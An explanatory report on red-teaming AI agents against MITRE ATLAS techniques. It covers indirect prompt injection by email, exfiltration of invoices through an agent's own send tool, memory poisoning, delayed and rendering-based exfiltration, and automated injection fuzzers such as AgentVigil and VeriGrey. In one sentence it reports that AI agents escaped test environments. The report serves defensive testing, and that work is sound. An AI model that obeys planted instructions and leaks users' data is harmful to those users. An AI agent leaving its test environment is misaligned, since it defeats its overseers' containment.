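# Red-Teaming AI Agents Against MITRE ATLAS Techniques: Prompt-Injection Fuzzing, Multi-Agent Scenarios and Supply-Chain Audits

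## AI agents, prompt injection and the ATLAS catalogue

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as email, a web browser, a code editor or a database, that acts over several steps to complete a task. These connections also expose it to attack, because much of what it reads comes from strangers. Security teams look for the resulting weaknesses by red-teaming, which is authorised testing where people or programs act as attackers. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), a public catalogue of known attacks that these teams can use to plan tests and report findings.

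### One task, step by step

Suppose an office worker asks an email agent to summarise the morning's inbox and point out anything that needs a reply today. The program around the model first assembles the context, a single block of text. It begins with the system prompt, in which the developer sets out the agent's job and rules. Descriptions of the available tools follow (list messages, open a message, search, send), and then the worker's request. The model reads all of this and outputs a request to list the new messages. The model cannot open a mailbox itself, so the program recognises the output as a tool call, runs it, and adds the result, eleven senders and subject lines, to the end of the context. The model reads the longer context and outputs a call to open the first message. This loop repeats until the model produces a summary instead of another tool call.

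Until the first tool result, every word in the context comes from the developer or the worker. After that, most of it comes from whoever wrote the emails. One of the eleven senders might be an attacker who has hidden a request in the message for the assistant to find recent invoices and send them to an outside address. If the model acts on that request, it outputs a call to search for invoices, then a call to send them. The program runs both because they look just like calls the worker might have wanted. The worker may still get an accurate summary and notice nothing.

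*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct such messages, represents the model's context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and d is the data (emails, web pages, tool results and stored memories). The model should follow the instructions in s and u and treat d only as material to work on. In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in u or d so that the model treats it as an authoritative instruction and gives a response that breaks the rules in s or departs from what the user wanted.

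The model receives all three parts as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes, and any token can influence its next action. Markers show where the system prompt ends and an email begins, but the markers are tokens too, and only training makes the model tend to give more weight to the text on one side of them. A programmer can send a database a command and its data separately, and the database will not run the data as a command, but a language model has no separate channel for data.

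Developers try to compensate for this by training models to rank their sources. Damianakis and Psounis compiled a rough order from several vendors' documents: the hard rules of the model's trainer come first, then the platform's system prompt, the developer's prompt and the user's message. Tool results, web pages, uploaded files, messages from other agents and text that a user merely quotes have no authority. Under this ranking, the attacker's email should carry no weight, however official its wording. But the ranking describes what vendors intend, and controlled measurements that Damianakis and Psounis cite found that widely used models do not reliably separate instructions from data. The two researchers also report broad agreement in the field that builders can contain prompt injection but not eliminate it. Some builders therefore restrict what an agent can do regardless of what it has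 read, for example by keeping the contents of private files away from the tool that sends mail. Such a restriction could stop the invoice theft, although the model would remain just as easy to confuse.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The email attack is an indirect prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in material the agent will read, and the user is usually the victim. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions into the agent's message box to override the developer's rules. For example, a shopper might get a store's support bot to recommend a competitor. Testers need to distinguish the two because a direct attacker sees each reply and can try again at once, while the sender of a hostile email may never learn what the agent did with it.

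Jailbreaking is different from prompt injection, although people often use the words interchangeably. A jailbreak attacks the model's safety training to get content that the model learned to refuse. It is defined by the attacker's goal, whereas an injection is defined by its method, which is to override an application's or a user's instructions. Damianakis and Psounis give examples of attacks that are one but not the other. Getting a translation tool to write computer code is only an injection, because it breaks the tool's rules but no safety rule. Coaxing forbidden content out of a model that has no system prompt is only a jailbreak, since there was no instruction to override. An attack can also be both, as when a planted web page causes an agent to produce something its safety training forbids. ATLAS gives them separate entries, LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) and LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054).

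### How ATLAS is organised

ATLAS is based on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of how intruders behave inside computer networks. According to *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide by the training company CyberDefenders, MITRE built the newer catalogue with Microsoft and other contributors, starting in 2020 under the name Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, and relaunched it as ATLAS in 2021. The first release under the new name, which MITRE (2021) dated to June 2021, had 30 techniques and 13 case studies.

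The catalogue is a matrix. Each column is a tactic, the attacker's aim at one stage, such as Reconnaissance, Initial Access or Exfiltration (stealing data). The techniques listed under each tactic are ways to achieve that aim, and some have sub-techniques. For example, in AML.T0005, Create Proxy AI Model, an attacker obtains a stand-in for the target to practise on. One way to do this, sub-technique AML.T0005.001, is to query the target many times and train a copy on the answers.

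MITRE's data file for release 2026.07 lists 16 tactics and links 14 of them to a counterpart in ATT&CK (MITRE, 2026). The other two are AI Model Access, which covers the level of access an attacker has to a model, from sending queries to holding its internal parameters, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as training a proxy or poisoning the target. Using these links, a team can describe a single intrusion across both catalogues, for example when an attacker steals an employee's password and then attacks the model. Under Lateral Movement, MITRE notes that agents are attractive targets inside a network because they commonly hold more permissions than a standard user account.

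ATLAS labels each technique by the kind of system it applies to: predictive AI, generative AI, agentic AI or "enterprise", meaning the surrounding organisation. A team testing an email agent can use the labels to rule out techniques like Evade AI Model (AML.T0015), which MITRE assigns only to predictive systems such as malware detectors. Ruling out the enterprise techniques too would be unwise, because they include Valid Accounts (AML.T0012), the abuse of existing passwords and keys, which can give an attacker access to an agent as easily as to any other system.

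Alongside the matrix, ATLAS has mitigations, which are defensive measures, and case studies, which break an attack down into the techniques it used. One case study covers a 2020 attack by Microsoft's red team on an internal model that decided on requests for cloud resources. According to the CyberDefenders guide, the team queried the model until they could build a working copy, searched the copy for inputs it handled wrongly, and used those inputs to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. The guide describes the case studies as real attacks on real systems, but this one was an authorised exercise, so the case studies can't all be counted as crimes.

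The maturity grades address that difference. MITRE introduced them in September 2025, and MITRE's *Updates* (2025) define three:

- *Feasible*: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- *Demonstrated*: it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system.
- *Realized*: a real attacker has used it in an incident.

All three grades occur within one family, AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010). MITRE grades the parent technique and its sub-technique on tampered models as realized, tampering with a container registry (a store of packaged software) as demonstrated, and tampering with hardware as only feasible. A broad technique's grade can therefore overstate the evidence for the variant a team plans to test. The grades also don't measure frequency or harm. A single incident is enough for a "realized" grade, and a "feasible" attack might still succeed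 against a particular agent on the first try.

### The turn to agents

In its first few years, ATLAS mainly covered attacks on models, such as fooling a classifier, copying a model or poisoning its training data. The September 2025 data release added the maturity grades and a group of techniques that apply only to systems with their own tools, memory and settings. Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, says it contributed 14 of these techniques and sub-techniques jointly with MITRE, adapting them from its open-source list, the AI Agents Attack Matrix. MITRE lists 15 additions, the extra one being Triggered, a new sub-technique of prompt injection.

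Several of these entries closely fit the inbox example. An attacker who wants to know what the agent can do would start with Discover AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0084), whose sub-techniques cover the agent's data sources, its tools and the events that trigger it, such as an incoming email. The theft of the invoices is Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, because the agent's own send function carries the data out in what looks like a legitimate action. If the hostile email also made the agent store a false note for later sessions, that would be the Memory sub-technique of AI Agent Context Poisoning, and the effect would remain even if the worker deleted the email.

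According to Zenity, MITRE's first update of 2026 added five more techniques that the company had contributed to. Three concern the tools an agent calls. A fourth, AI Agent Clickbait (AML.T0100), covers web pages built to lure a browsing agent into clicking a link or copying code. The fifth, AI Service API (AML.T0096), came from the SesameOp incident, in which attackers used an OpenAI API as a hidden channel for sending commands to machines they had already compromised. Zenity has a commercial interest in drawing attention to these threats, and it has considerable influence on this part of the catalogue. Each entry has a maturity grade, which readers can check before judging the threat by its name.

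In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank 16 organisations, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and several large banks, for contributing to ATLAS through Secure AI, a project that began in 2024. They credit the project with developing, updating or expanding more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. These figures combine new and revised entries, so they do not show how much ATLAS grew. The project also moved ATLAS to monthly releases and added a maturity filter to the website. The work also draws on new incidents. In February, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, mapped to ATLAS techniques.

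MITRE updates ATLAS monthly, so any total is soon out of date, and secondary pages give different totals largely because they describe different months. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a vendor's guide, still gives the November 2025 totals of 84 techniques and 56 sub-techniques. AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an archived copy of MITRE's data file, lists 101 techniques for May 2026. EC-Council, a certification body, gives 170 techniques, apparently because it includes sub-techniques.

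| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | not given | 13 | MITRE |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 | MITRE |
| November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 | Vectra AI |
| May 2026 | 16 | 101 | about 70 | 35 (EC-Council; month not stated) | 57 | AICSR, CyberDefenders |

The July 2026 release keeps the 16 tactics, but the May totals for techniques and sub-techniques may be out of date. On 31 July, MITRE created at least one sub-technique, Modify Prompt Construction Logic (AML.T0018.003), which covers tampering with the templates packaged with a model. Publishing poisoned datasets, a separate technique in May, is now a sub-technique under a newer number, AML.T0115. A test report that cites ATLAS identifiers should therefore also name the release, or later readers may not be able to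 find them.

ATLAS has 16 tactics, as it did in 2021, but the match is a coincidence. MITRE's file shows that four of the current tactics were created in October 2023 or later. The newest, Lateral Movement, was added in late October 2025 and raised the total from 15 to 16. ATLAS has gaps and is still small compared with the Enterprise part of ATT&CK, which had 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in October 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

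### Measuring an attack

Two measures recur in research on agents. *Attack success rate* is the share of attempts, tasks or runs in which the attack reached its goal. *Benign utility* is the share of ordinary tasks that an agent completes when nobody attacks it.

Suppose testers write 40 inbox tasks, plant one hostile email in each, and run every task five times because a model's output varies from run to run. The agent sends off the invoices in 30 of the 200 runs, so the attack success rate is 15% per run. Those 30 runs come from 12 tasks, so if one bad run is enough to count a task as lost, the rate is 30% per task. Both figures are correct, but either would mislead if reported without its unit. If the 30 successful attacks had been spread randomly across the runs, about 56% of the tasks would have had at least one. Instead they cluster in 12 tasks, and the testers would want to find out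 what those tasks have in common.

Next, the testers remove the hostile emails and run each task once. The agent completes 36 of 40, a benign utility of 90%. The developer then installs a filter that holds back suspicious messages. The attack now succeeds in 6 of 200 runs, or 3%, but the agent completes 24 of the 40 ordinary tasks, or 60%, because the filter also holds back genuine mail. Many owners would reject that trade-off. The attack success rate means little without benign utility, because an agent that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero and still be useless.

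The choice of unit matters just as much in published results. Damianakis and Psounis calculated that about 2% of the distinct submissions to two public competitions, LLMail-Inject and the SaTML capture-the-flag contest, achieved their objective. Because this rate is per submission and includes clumsy first attempts, it does not estimate how often a persistent attacker eventually succeeds.

A low rate also depends on which attacks the testers thought to try. In Damianakis and Psounis's formulation, the attacker looks for the text most likely to make a judge (a person or a program) decide that the agent's response meets the attacker's objective. An experiment estimates the probability of that verdict only for the texts it tests. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10²⁵⁰ possible texts of 50 tokens, far too many to test.

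## How a red-team exercise is built from ATLAS techniques

No team can test every text an attacker might write, so an exercise begins by choosing which attacks to try and which parts of the system to try them on. ATLAS helps with those choices, but it is a catalogue, not a procedure for running a test. Published guidance on how to run one is short and scattered. Expel, a security company, recommends listing every AI system in use, matching each to ATLAS tactics, comparing the result with the attacks the organisation can already detect, and then using ATLAS techniques to decide what to test on the riskiest systems. Promptfoo, which makes a tool for testing language-model applications, advises teams to combine tactics as an attacker would and to cover the whole attack, not just its first or last stage. Other parts of an exercise, such as written permission and rules of evidence, come from ordinary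 network red-teaming.

### Permission and a map of the agent

The system's owner first agrees to the test in writing. For an email assistant, the agreement would name the mailboxes the testers may write to, the tools they may trigger, the people who can stop the test, and what happens to any private data the testers see. Permission is harder to get for agents because their tools often reach services that other companies own. The company that uses the assistant may rent the model, the mail service and the customer database from three suppliers, and it can't authorize attacks on their systems.

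The testers then map what the agent reads, which tools it can use, what each tool can change, what it remembers and which events start it. ATLAS covers most of this under Discover AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0084), since an attacker wants the same information. The July data file, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), also has a newer entry, Call Chains (AML.T0084.003), for paths in an agent's software that carry text from a user or model to a function that runs it as code. The map should also show where the agent's passwords and keys are stored. MITRE notes that builders often leave them in poorly protected configuration files for convenience.

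Testers can get this map from the developer or try to work it out themselves, sometimes by asking the agent what tools it has. Being given the full map leaves them more time to look for the worst possible outcome, while working it out shows them how much an outsider could learn. The final report needs to state whether the team was given the map, because an attack that took a day with it might take an outsider much longer.

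### Choosing techniques

The map rules out some techniques at once. For example, an assistant with no long-term memory doesn't need to be tested for memory poisoning. ATLAS's platform labels can shorten the list further, but testers also have to read the descriptions, because the "agentic AI" label leaves out other threats to agents besides stolen passwords. Drive-by Compromise (AML.T0078) covers an agent that picks up hostile instructions from a website, yet MITRE labels it only "enterprise". Web Session Cookie (AML.T0091.001), added in June 2026, covers the use of a stolen browser session to enter an agent's control panel, and MITRE labels it only "predictive AI".

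Maturity grades help a team decide what to test first. In the July release, MITRE grades Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) as "realized", meaning a real attacker has used it. It grades context poisoning, discovery of an agent's configuration and collection of data through an agent as only "demonstrated". Filtering for realized techniques would therefore include the exfiltration but exclude several steps that can lead to it. It makes more sense to use the grade to choose which outcome to test, then add whatever steps an attacker would need to reach it.

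### Joining the steps into a scenario

In an exercise that ATLAS dates to June 2025, for example, Zenity combined these steps to attack a customer-service agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. According to PromptRiskDB, a site that republishes ATLAS data, the researchers first identified an inbox that an AI agent managed. They used prompt injections to learn what the agent knew and which tools it had, then wrote a prompt that made it retrieve private customer records and send them out with its own email tool. In ATLAS terms, the main steps after the injection were discovery (AML.T0084), collection (AML.T0085) and exfiltration (AML.T0086).

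Testing the whole chain and counting how often each step succeeds shows where a repair would help. In the earlier inbox example, the assistant sent the invoices in 30 of 200 runs. Suppose that, according to the logs, it began to follow the hostile email in 60 runs and sent the invoices in 30 of those. The overall rate is 60/200 × 30/60, or 15%. Better model training might reduce the first fraction, while a limit on the send tool would reduce the second. A team that recorded only the 15% couldn't tell which fraction a later repair had changed.

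Many real attacks would also include steps in the ordinary network, so testers combine steps from ATLAS and ATT&CK. An attacker who steals a support worker's browser session could open the agent's control panel and change its settings without writing a hostile prompt. MITRE links this use of a stolen session to T1550.004 in ATT&CK. An attack can also move from the agent into the network. For example, someone who finds a database key in the agent's configuration can log in to the database directly.

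Neither catalogue is enough on its own for such a scenario. The July file gives no ATT&CK counterpart for context poisoning or for exfiltration through an agent's tool, while ATT&CK has far more detail on how intruders move through a network. Security staff tend to organise their alerts by ATT&CK identifiers, so a report that includes them is easier to act on. According to MITRE, ATT&CK's October 2026 release added techniques focused on AI, so testers need to check both catalogues before they describe a step as new.

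### A plan for the email assistant

The table applies three techniques to the assistant from the inbox example. The attacker can email the worker but has no company account. The assistant can search and send messages and save notes for later sessions.

| Technique | Question | What counts as failure | Matching mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Prompt Injection, indirect (AML.T0051) | Can an incoming email change what the assistant does? | After opening the planted email, the assistant makes a tool call that the worker's request did not require | Block sensitive tools while the context contains text from outsiders |
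| AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080) | Does the email still affect the assistant in a later session? | The assistant saves a note that originated in the email, and the note changes its actions in a new session | Require the worker's approval before the assistant saves anything to memory |
| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) | Can private data leave through the assistant's own tools? | A marked, fictitious invoice appears in a message addressed to the testers' outside account | Restrict what the send tool may do and to whom it may write (AML.M0028) |

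The team defines the failure conditions before the first run. Otherwise testers may be tempted to count any odd behavior as a successful attack, and developers to explain every success away. The team also needs to decide in advance how to count borderline cases, such as when the assistant drafts the message without sending it, or forwards the invoices and then tells the worker that it ignored a suspicious email. Each condition in the table therefore concerns an action that leaves a record, regardless of what the assistant writes about it.

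MITRE describes a weakness in the first mitigation in its entry for Delay Execution of LLM Instructions (AML.T0094). An attacker uses hostile text to instruct the agent to wait for a later message or keyword before acting, and by then the block on its tools may have ended. Testers who stop watching after the first summary would miss the attack and record a pass. PromptRiskDB lists a February 2024 exercise in which the security blog Embrace the Red demonstrated a delayed attack on Google's Gemini.

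The third row can also miss data that leaves through LLM Response Rendering (AML.T0077). In this technique, the user's interface loads an image whose web address contains the data, so the agent never calls its send tool. A team that wants to know whether invoices can leave by any route has to record outgoing web requests as well as tool calls.

ATLAS doesn't list a defence for every technique, so developers will often have to design the repair themselves. PromptRiskDB links exfiltration to AML.M0028, a defence that concerns the permissions of an agent's tools, but shows none against an attacker discovering which tools an agent has (AML.T0084.001). D3FEND, MITRE's separate catalogue of defences, imports the exfiltration technique, but its entry, *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, has no defensive details yet.

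The plan also doesn't specify which emails the testers send. They can write a few by hand or generate many by fuzzing. The failure conditions are the same either way, so the team can compare the results.

### Keeping the test contained

An agent with real tools can do harm during a test. Testers can reduce the risk by giving it fake invoices, test accounts, keys that expire after the exercise, and a mail server that records outgoing messages without delivering them. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had left test environments, as Reuters reported in December.

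The testers' own tools need protection as well. Caldera, MITRE's open-source platform for automating attacks on an organisation's own network, has a control server that sends commands to the machines under test, so an intruder who took over the server could do the same. MITRE's *Caldera* recommends keeping the server in a secure environment and off the internet, because its web interface has only basic security features. In February 2025, the developers also asked users to install a patch for a vulnerability.

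Planted material can remain after the exercise ends. MITRE warns that a hostile prompt introduced through email or a ticketing system may stay there for a long time and affect several users and AI tools. In a shared chat channel, one person's message can influence how an agent treats everyone else. A changed configuration file affects every agent that uses it. Testers therefore need to list everything they plant and keep a clean copy of the agent's memory and settings so they can restore them afterward.

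The team also needs that clean copy between runs. If the first hostile email leaves a false note in memory, the second run starts with an assistant that the attack has altered. Any failure in that run might come from the old note, in which case the team would count one successful attack twice.

### Logs, findings and retests

To reconstruct a failure, the team needs the model version, the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the full context and every tool call with its contents. For memory tests, it also needs the memory before and after each run. These records should come from the server, because a screenshot might leave out the cause of the failure. MITRE notes that chat windows often don't show an injected prompt during an ongoing conversation.

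The same logs can show whether the defenders would have noticed the attack. PromptRiskDB lists logging requests to AI services (AML.M0024) as a mitigation for data theft through those services. If the assistant sends out an invoice and no alert follows, the company needs to fix both the assistant's behaviour and its own monitoring.

A finding in the final report might read: "AML.T0086, ATLAS release 2026.07: the assistant sent marked invoices to an outside account in 30 of 200 runs, covering 12 of 40 tasks." Another team can use the identifier to look up the technique and compare results, and the counts show how often the attack succeeded and on how many tasks. A useful finding also describes the starting conditions and the testers' suggested fix, because a developer can't tell from the identifier alone which tool or permission caused the problem.

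After the developer makes a repair, the testers repeat the original attacks and add new versions of them. Microsoft's fix for the weakness that Zenity reported stopped Zenity's original prompts, but according to the case study, other prompts might still succeed. A retest using only the original prompts would have missed that possibility. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) also recommends repeating tests whenever an application's structure changes. A new tool or data source can matter as much as a new model because it gives attackers another way into or out of the application.

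Srivastava and colleagues point out that attack success rates vary from session to session, so a short retest can be misleading. Suppose a developer repairs the email assistant and the testers see no successful attacks in 20 new runs. If the true rate were still 15%, that result would have a 4% chance of occurring (0.85²⁰). The repair has probably helped, but the remaining rate could still be almost 14% at 95% confidence. After 200 clean runs, that upper limit falls to about 1.5%.

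These limits assume that the runs are independent and that the retest uses similar attacks. The 30 failures in the inbox example clustered in 12 tasks, so 200 runs of a few easy tasks would be much weaker evidence than 200 runs spread over many tasks. No number of clean runs shows that the assistant would resist a different kind of attack.

### MITRE's own emulation work

Adversary emulation tests a system by reproducing the behaviour of known attackers. MITRE has worked on this for AI systems since before agents arrived. In March 2023, it announced Arsenal, a plugin for Caldera that it had developed with Microsoft (MITRE, 2023). Arsenal used Microsoft's Counterfit, a library of attacks on machine-learning models, so that security staff could run ATLAS techniques without being experts in machine learning. Charles Clancy, a senior vice president at MITRE, argued that other automated tools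 were better suited to researching weaknesses within a model than to studying the threats it would face in a company network.

Arsenal began with only a few attacker profiles, and MITRE and Microsoft said they planned to add more. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the plugin's code had not changed between August 2023 and November 2024. Arsenal's original design therefore predates ATLAS's agent techniques by about two years.

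A newer project comes from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which does security research with member companies. Its *Secure AI* (2025) set out a plan for playbooks, written sequences of steps that teams could use to red-team AI systems with ATLAS. A year later, Cunningham and Dotter reported that the project had produced guidance, best practices and playbook structures. The initial scenarios included prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. The team wrote the supporting code for Ansible, a program that runs listed steps automatically, so that users could run the scenario with different models.

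In May 2026, Cunningham and Dotter said the team planned to publish the code through ATLAS's GitHub account and build new plugins for Caldera. Neither had clearly appeared by the end of the year. In August, MITRE's GitHub account had 16 repositories, and those displayed most prominently included no emulation code. They did include the ATLAS Agent, which answers questions about the catalogue and which MITRE had still described as planned in May. The emulation code may be in a less visible repository, but the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* listed no further announcement about Secure AI or emulation as of 4 December.

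Caldera's 17 default plugins in August included tools for industrial equipment and incident response, but none specifically for AI systems. In December 2025, the platform entered the Apache Incubator, where the Apache Software Foundation prepares new projects, as a contribution from MITRE. The Apache Software Foundation's *Caldera* (2026) shows that in April one mentor suggested that Apache consider dropping the project because its developers were not using the required mailing lists. By June the developers had moved the code to Apache but had not yet made a release there.

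Even if MITRE publishes the chatbot scenario, teams will need to adapt it for agents. A chatbot that only writes replies can be tricked into giving a bad answer, but it can't send an invoice or save a false note. Tests of AML.T0080 and AML.T0086 need an agent with memory and tools, along with records of how it used them.

### ATLAS labels on existing tests

Many teams will first meet ATLAS as an option in a testing tool. Promptfoo, for example, has a setting that runs a collection of its existing checks, grouped by ATLAS tactic. Its documentation lists checks for 15 of the 16 tactics and marks AI Model Access as a gap, yet also describes the full collection as a test against all ATLAS tactics.

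A test's ATLAS label can also be a poor match for what the test checks. In ATLAS, Resource Development covers how attackers acquire what they need for an attack, such as accounts, infrastructure or a copy of a model. Promptfoo's tests under that heading check whether a chatbot refuses to help with cybercrime, illegal drugs and weapons. Those are reasonable safety tests, but such refusals don't stop an attacker from opening fake accounts or training a proxy model. Most of that activity takes place outside the chatbot, so a tool that sends prompts to the chatbot can't observe it.

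Promptfoo also uses the same check for indirect prompt injection under the Initial Access, AI Attack Staging and Exfiltration tactics. This is defensible, since a hostile email can play a part at all three stages. But a developer who sees results under all three headings may think Promptfoo ran three different tests.

A test for a technique starts from what the attacker does and sets up the conditions in which the attack could succeed. For AML.T0086, the agent needs private data, a tool that can send or write something, and a destination the attacker controls. The tester then examines the tool calls, because an assistant that never reveals an invoice in its replies might still email one to a stranger. Several of Promptfoo's Exfiltration checks instead look for leaks of personal data or of the system prompt, which can happen in a chatbot with no tools.

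Other products attach ATLAS labels to something further removed from the system under test, such as staff training. Immersive Labs' *Visualize your AI threat defense coverage against MITRE ATLAS* (2026) introduces a chart that fills in as employees complete training exercises. The chart might help a manager plan training, but it measures what staff have practised, and the company's agents could still be vulnerable to every technique on it.

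ATT&CK users have had a similar problem. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense examined 144 rules for detecting attacks in Windows security logs and concluded that their ATT&CK labels did not show how deep or how good the coverage was. A list of ATLAS techniques covered by tests proves little unless it also records what the tool sent in each test, which parts of the agent it could reach and what it counted as failure.

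### How practitioners work

Evidence on everyday practice comes mainly from people who test chatbots. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of hostile prompts. Fifteen were PhD students and only three worked in industry, although the researchers had invited 16 industry practitioners. The study excluded projects on security exploits and code generation. The interviews therefore provide little evidence about how corporate security teams use ATLAS, but they show how researchers build the prompt collections that others may later reuse.

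Nineteen of the 22 participants worked on single-turn attacks, in which the tester sends one prompt and judges one reply. This approach would miss much of the email assistant's plan, because a hostile note might have no effect until a later session. One participant who studied longer conversations described models that refused an openly harmful request but complied when the user hid the aim over several messages.

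Ten participants reused existing prompt collections, often so that their results could be compared with those of earlier papers that had used them. They usually adopted the collections' definitions of harm too, though one participant removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a widely used collection, after disagreeing with their labels. Others complained that many prompts in popular collections were rewordings of the same request, so a large test could cover few distinct behaviours. A participant who built new collections started by asking what the application was for. Srivastava and colleagues likewise recommend testing a bank's chatbot, for example, with questions about banking.

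Red-teamers often found it difficult to tell whether an attack had worked. A prompt might succeed once and fail on the next attempt, or a model might refuse at the start of a reply and then give the harmful answer. It was also unclear whether a reply to a dangerous question counted as harmful if its instructions were wrong and could not work. Many red-teamers used other models as judges because they had too much material to read; one had run a competition that produced more than two million chats.

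Part of this is easier with agents, because testers can check a mail server's records to see whether an invoice left the company. But they may need someone who knows the business to judge whether a summary was subtly misleading or whether a strange but harmless tool call should count. None of the participants had worked with experts from outside computer science on red-teaming.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues classed 20 of the 22 practitioners as treating red-teaming mainly as a search problem. These 20 cared about how many attacks succeeded, how varied those attacks were and, in some cases, how much each query cost.

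## Experiments with automated prompt-injection fuzzing

Prompt-injection fuzzing uses a program to search for attacks that work. The program writes an attack, tries it on the agent and uses the result to write the next one. The method comes from ordinary software testing. OSS-Fuzz, a service that fuzzes open-source software, has found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities across 1,000 projects (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, *VeriGrey*, 2026). A conventional fuzzer can alter its input almost at random, for example by flipping a byte in an image file to see whether the viewer crashes. Random changes to a hostile email would mostly produce nonsense, so fuzzers for agents use a second language model to write the variations.

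### The fuzzing loop

Wang, Siu and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTVIGIL*, published an early version of the loop for indirect prompt injection. Their program, AgentVigil, works in five steps:

1. It starts with a collection of known attacks from research papers, online sources and people's own ideas.
2. It picks one, and a helper model rewrites it or combines it with another.
3. It puts the new text where an attacker could put it, such as in an email or a product review, and runs the agent on a sample of ordinary tasks.
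4. It scores the text by the share of tasks on which the attack worked, with a bonus for tasks that no earlier text had broken.
5. It adds the text to the collection and chooses the next one to vary, favouring high scores but also giving rarely used texts a chance.

Without the bonus, the program might keep refining one attack that works only on easy tasks. The allowance for rarely used texts matters because agents are unpredictable, and a promising attack can fail its first trials by chance.

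The loop's results depend on how well it scores each attempt, but an outside attacker often learns only whether the attack worked. Suppose a theft of invoices takes four steps, and a mediocre hostile email has a 30% chance of getting the agent through each one. The whole attack succeeds about once in 120 runs (0.3⁴). A tester who sees only outcomes would record mostly failures and couldn't tell this email from one that the agent ignores completely. If the tester could also see each step, they would notice that the agent completes the first one in about 30% of runs, and would know to keep working on this email.

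Wang and colleagues warn that such sparse feedback can reduce fuzzing to a random search. AgentVigil compensates by starting with a strong collection, so that some attacks succeed in the first round and the program can learn from them. Later researchers have tried to learn more from each failure.

### Searching by outcome alone

Wang and colleagues tested AgentVigil on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an assistant's email, calendar, messaging, travel and banking tools. AgentDojo pairs ordinary user tasks with an attacker's goals and uses code to check whether the agent achieved each goal. The researchers fuzzed an agent built on OpenAI's o3-mini with 142 of these pairs and held back another 173.

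AgentDojo's hand-written attacks worked on 38% of the fuzzing pairs. AgentVigil's starting collection reached 63%, and ten rounds of fuzzing raised that to 71%. On a second benchmark, in which a GPT-4o agent used simulated websites, the three figures were 36%, 54% and 70%. The starting collection therefore accounted for 25 of the 33 points gained on the first benchmark and 18 of the 34 on the second. Fuzzing improved the results but did not replace the people who wrote the earlier attacks. When AgentVigil started from AgentDojo's attacks instead, it stopped improving after about four rounds.

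The attacks worked nearly as well on the held-back pairs, succeeding on 65% compared with 34% for the hand-written ones, so the program had not merely fitted them to particular tasks. They transferred much less well to other models. On AgentDojo's held-back pairs, the attacks developed against o3-mini succeeded on 19% with GPT-4o, compared with 25% for the hand-written attacks. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rates were 4% and 8%. Wang and colleagues suspect that Claude was more vulnerable to simpler attack texts. A low success rate for attacks developed against another model is therefore weak evidence that a model would resist attacks a fuzzer develops against it directly.

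The same problem affects their tests of defences. AgentVigil developed its attacks against undefended agents, and the researchers then tried those attacks on agents with defences added. In three of the six comparisons, the fuzzed texts did worse than the hand-written ones. Although a fuzzer wrote them, these attacks were static because they were written in advance. An adaptive test would have rerun the search with each defence switched on.

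### Following the tool calls

Developers can see more of an agent's behavior than outsiders can, and VeriGrey, a program built by Zhang and colleagues, uses this access to record every tool the agent calls and the order of the calls. If an attack fails but produces a new sequence of calls, VeriGrey keeps it for further work. It also makes more variations of attacks that led the agent to a new tool or a new transition between tools. Conventional fuzzers similarly favor inputs that reach new parts of a program's code. Code coverage would be a poor guide for agents, because the same few lines can run whether the model reads a harmless file or a secret one.

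VeriGrey also changes how the helper model writes by tying the attacker's goal to the task the user gave the agent, instead of looking for one text that works everywhere.

The team ran VeriGrey on all 97 user tasks in AgentDojo, with up to 100 runs and an average of 8.7 attacker goals per task. With GPT-4.1 it reached 70.7% of the goals, against 37.7% for a simpler fuzzer that used only outcomes. The 70.7% is the share of goals that the agent carried out at least once, which is a different measure from AgentVigil's nearly identical 71%. About six successful runs in 100 could produce it. With roughly 11 runs available per goal, an attack that works 5% of the time would have a 43% chance of succeeding at least once.

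The comparison also does not show that VeriGrey is better than AgentVigil. AgentVigil's code was not public, so Zhang and colleagues built a simplified imitation, which varied every text once and had no scoring. When they removed features from VeriGrey one at a time, the rate fell to 59.6% without the tool-call feedback and to 44.0% without the link to the user's task, so the way VeriGrey wrote its attacks mattered more than the tool-call feedback.

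As expected from the sparse-signal argument, the feedback helped most on goals that AgentDojo classes as hard, which usually take more steps. Removing it cut the rate from 43.3% to 21.6% on those goals, but only from 88.1% to 79.1% on easy ones.

VeriGrey reached 81.7% of the goals with the open-weight model Qwen3 235B and 47.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In each experiment, the same model both wrote the attacks and ran the agent, so these figures can't be used to rank the models' security. Gemini's lower figure could be due to better resistance or weaker attacks.

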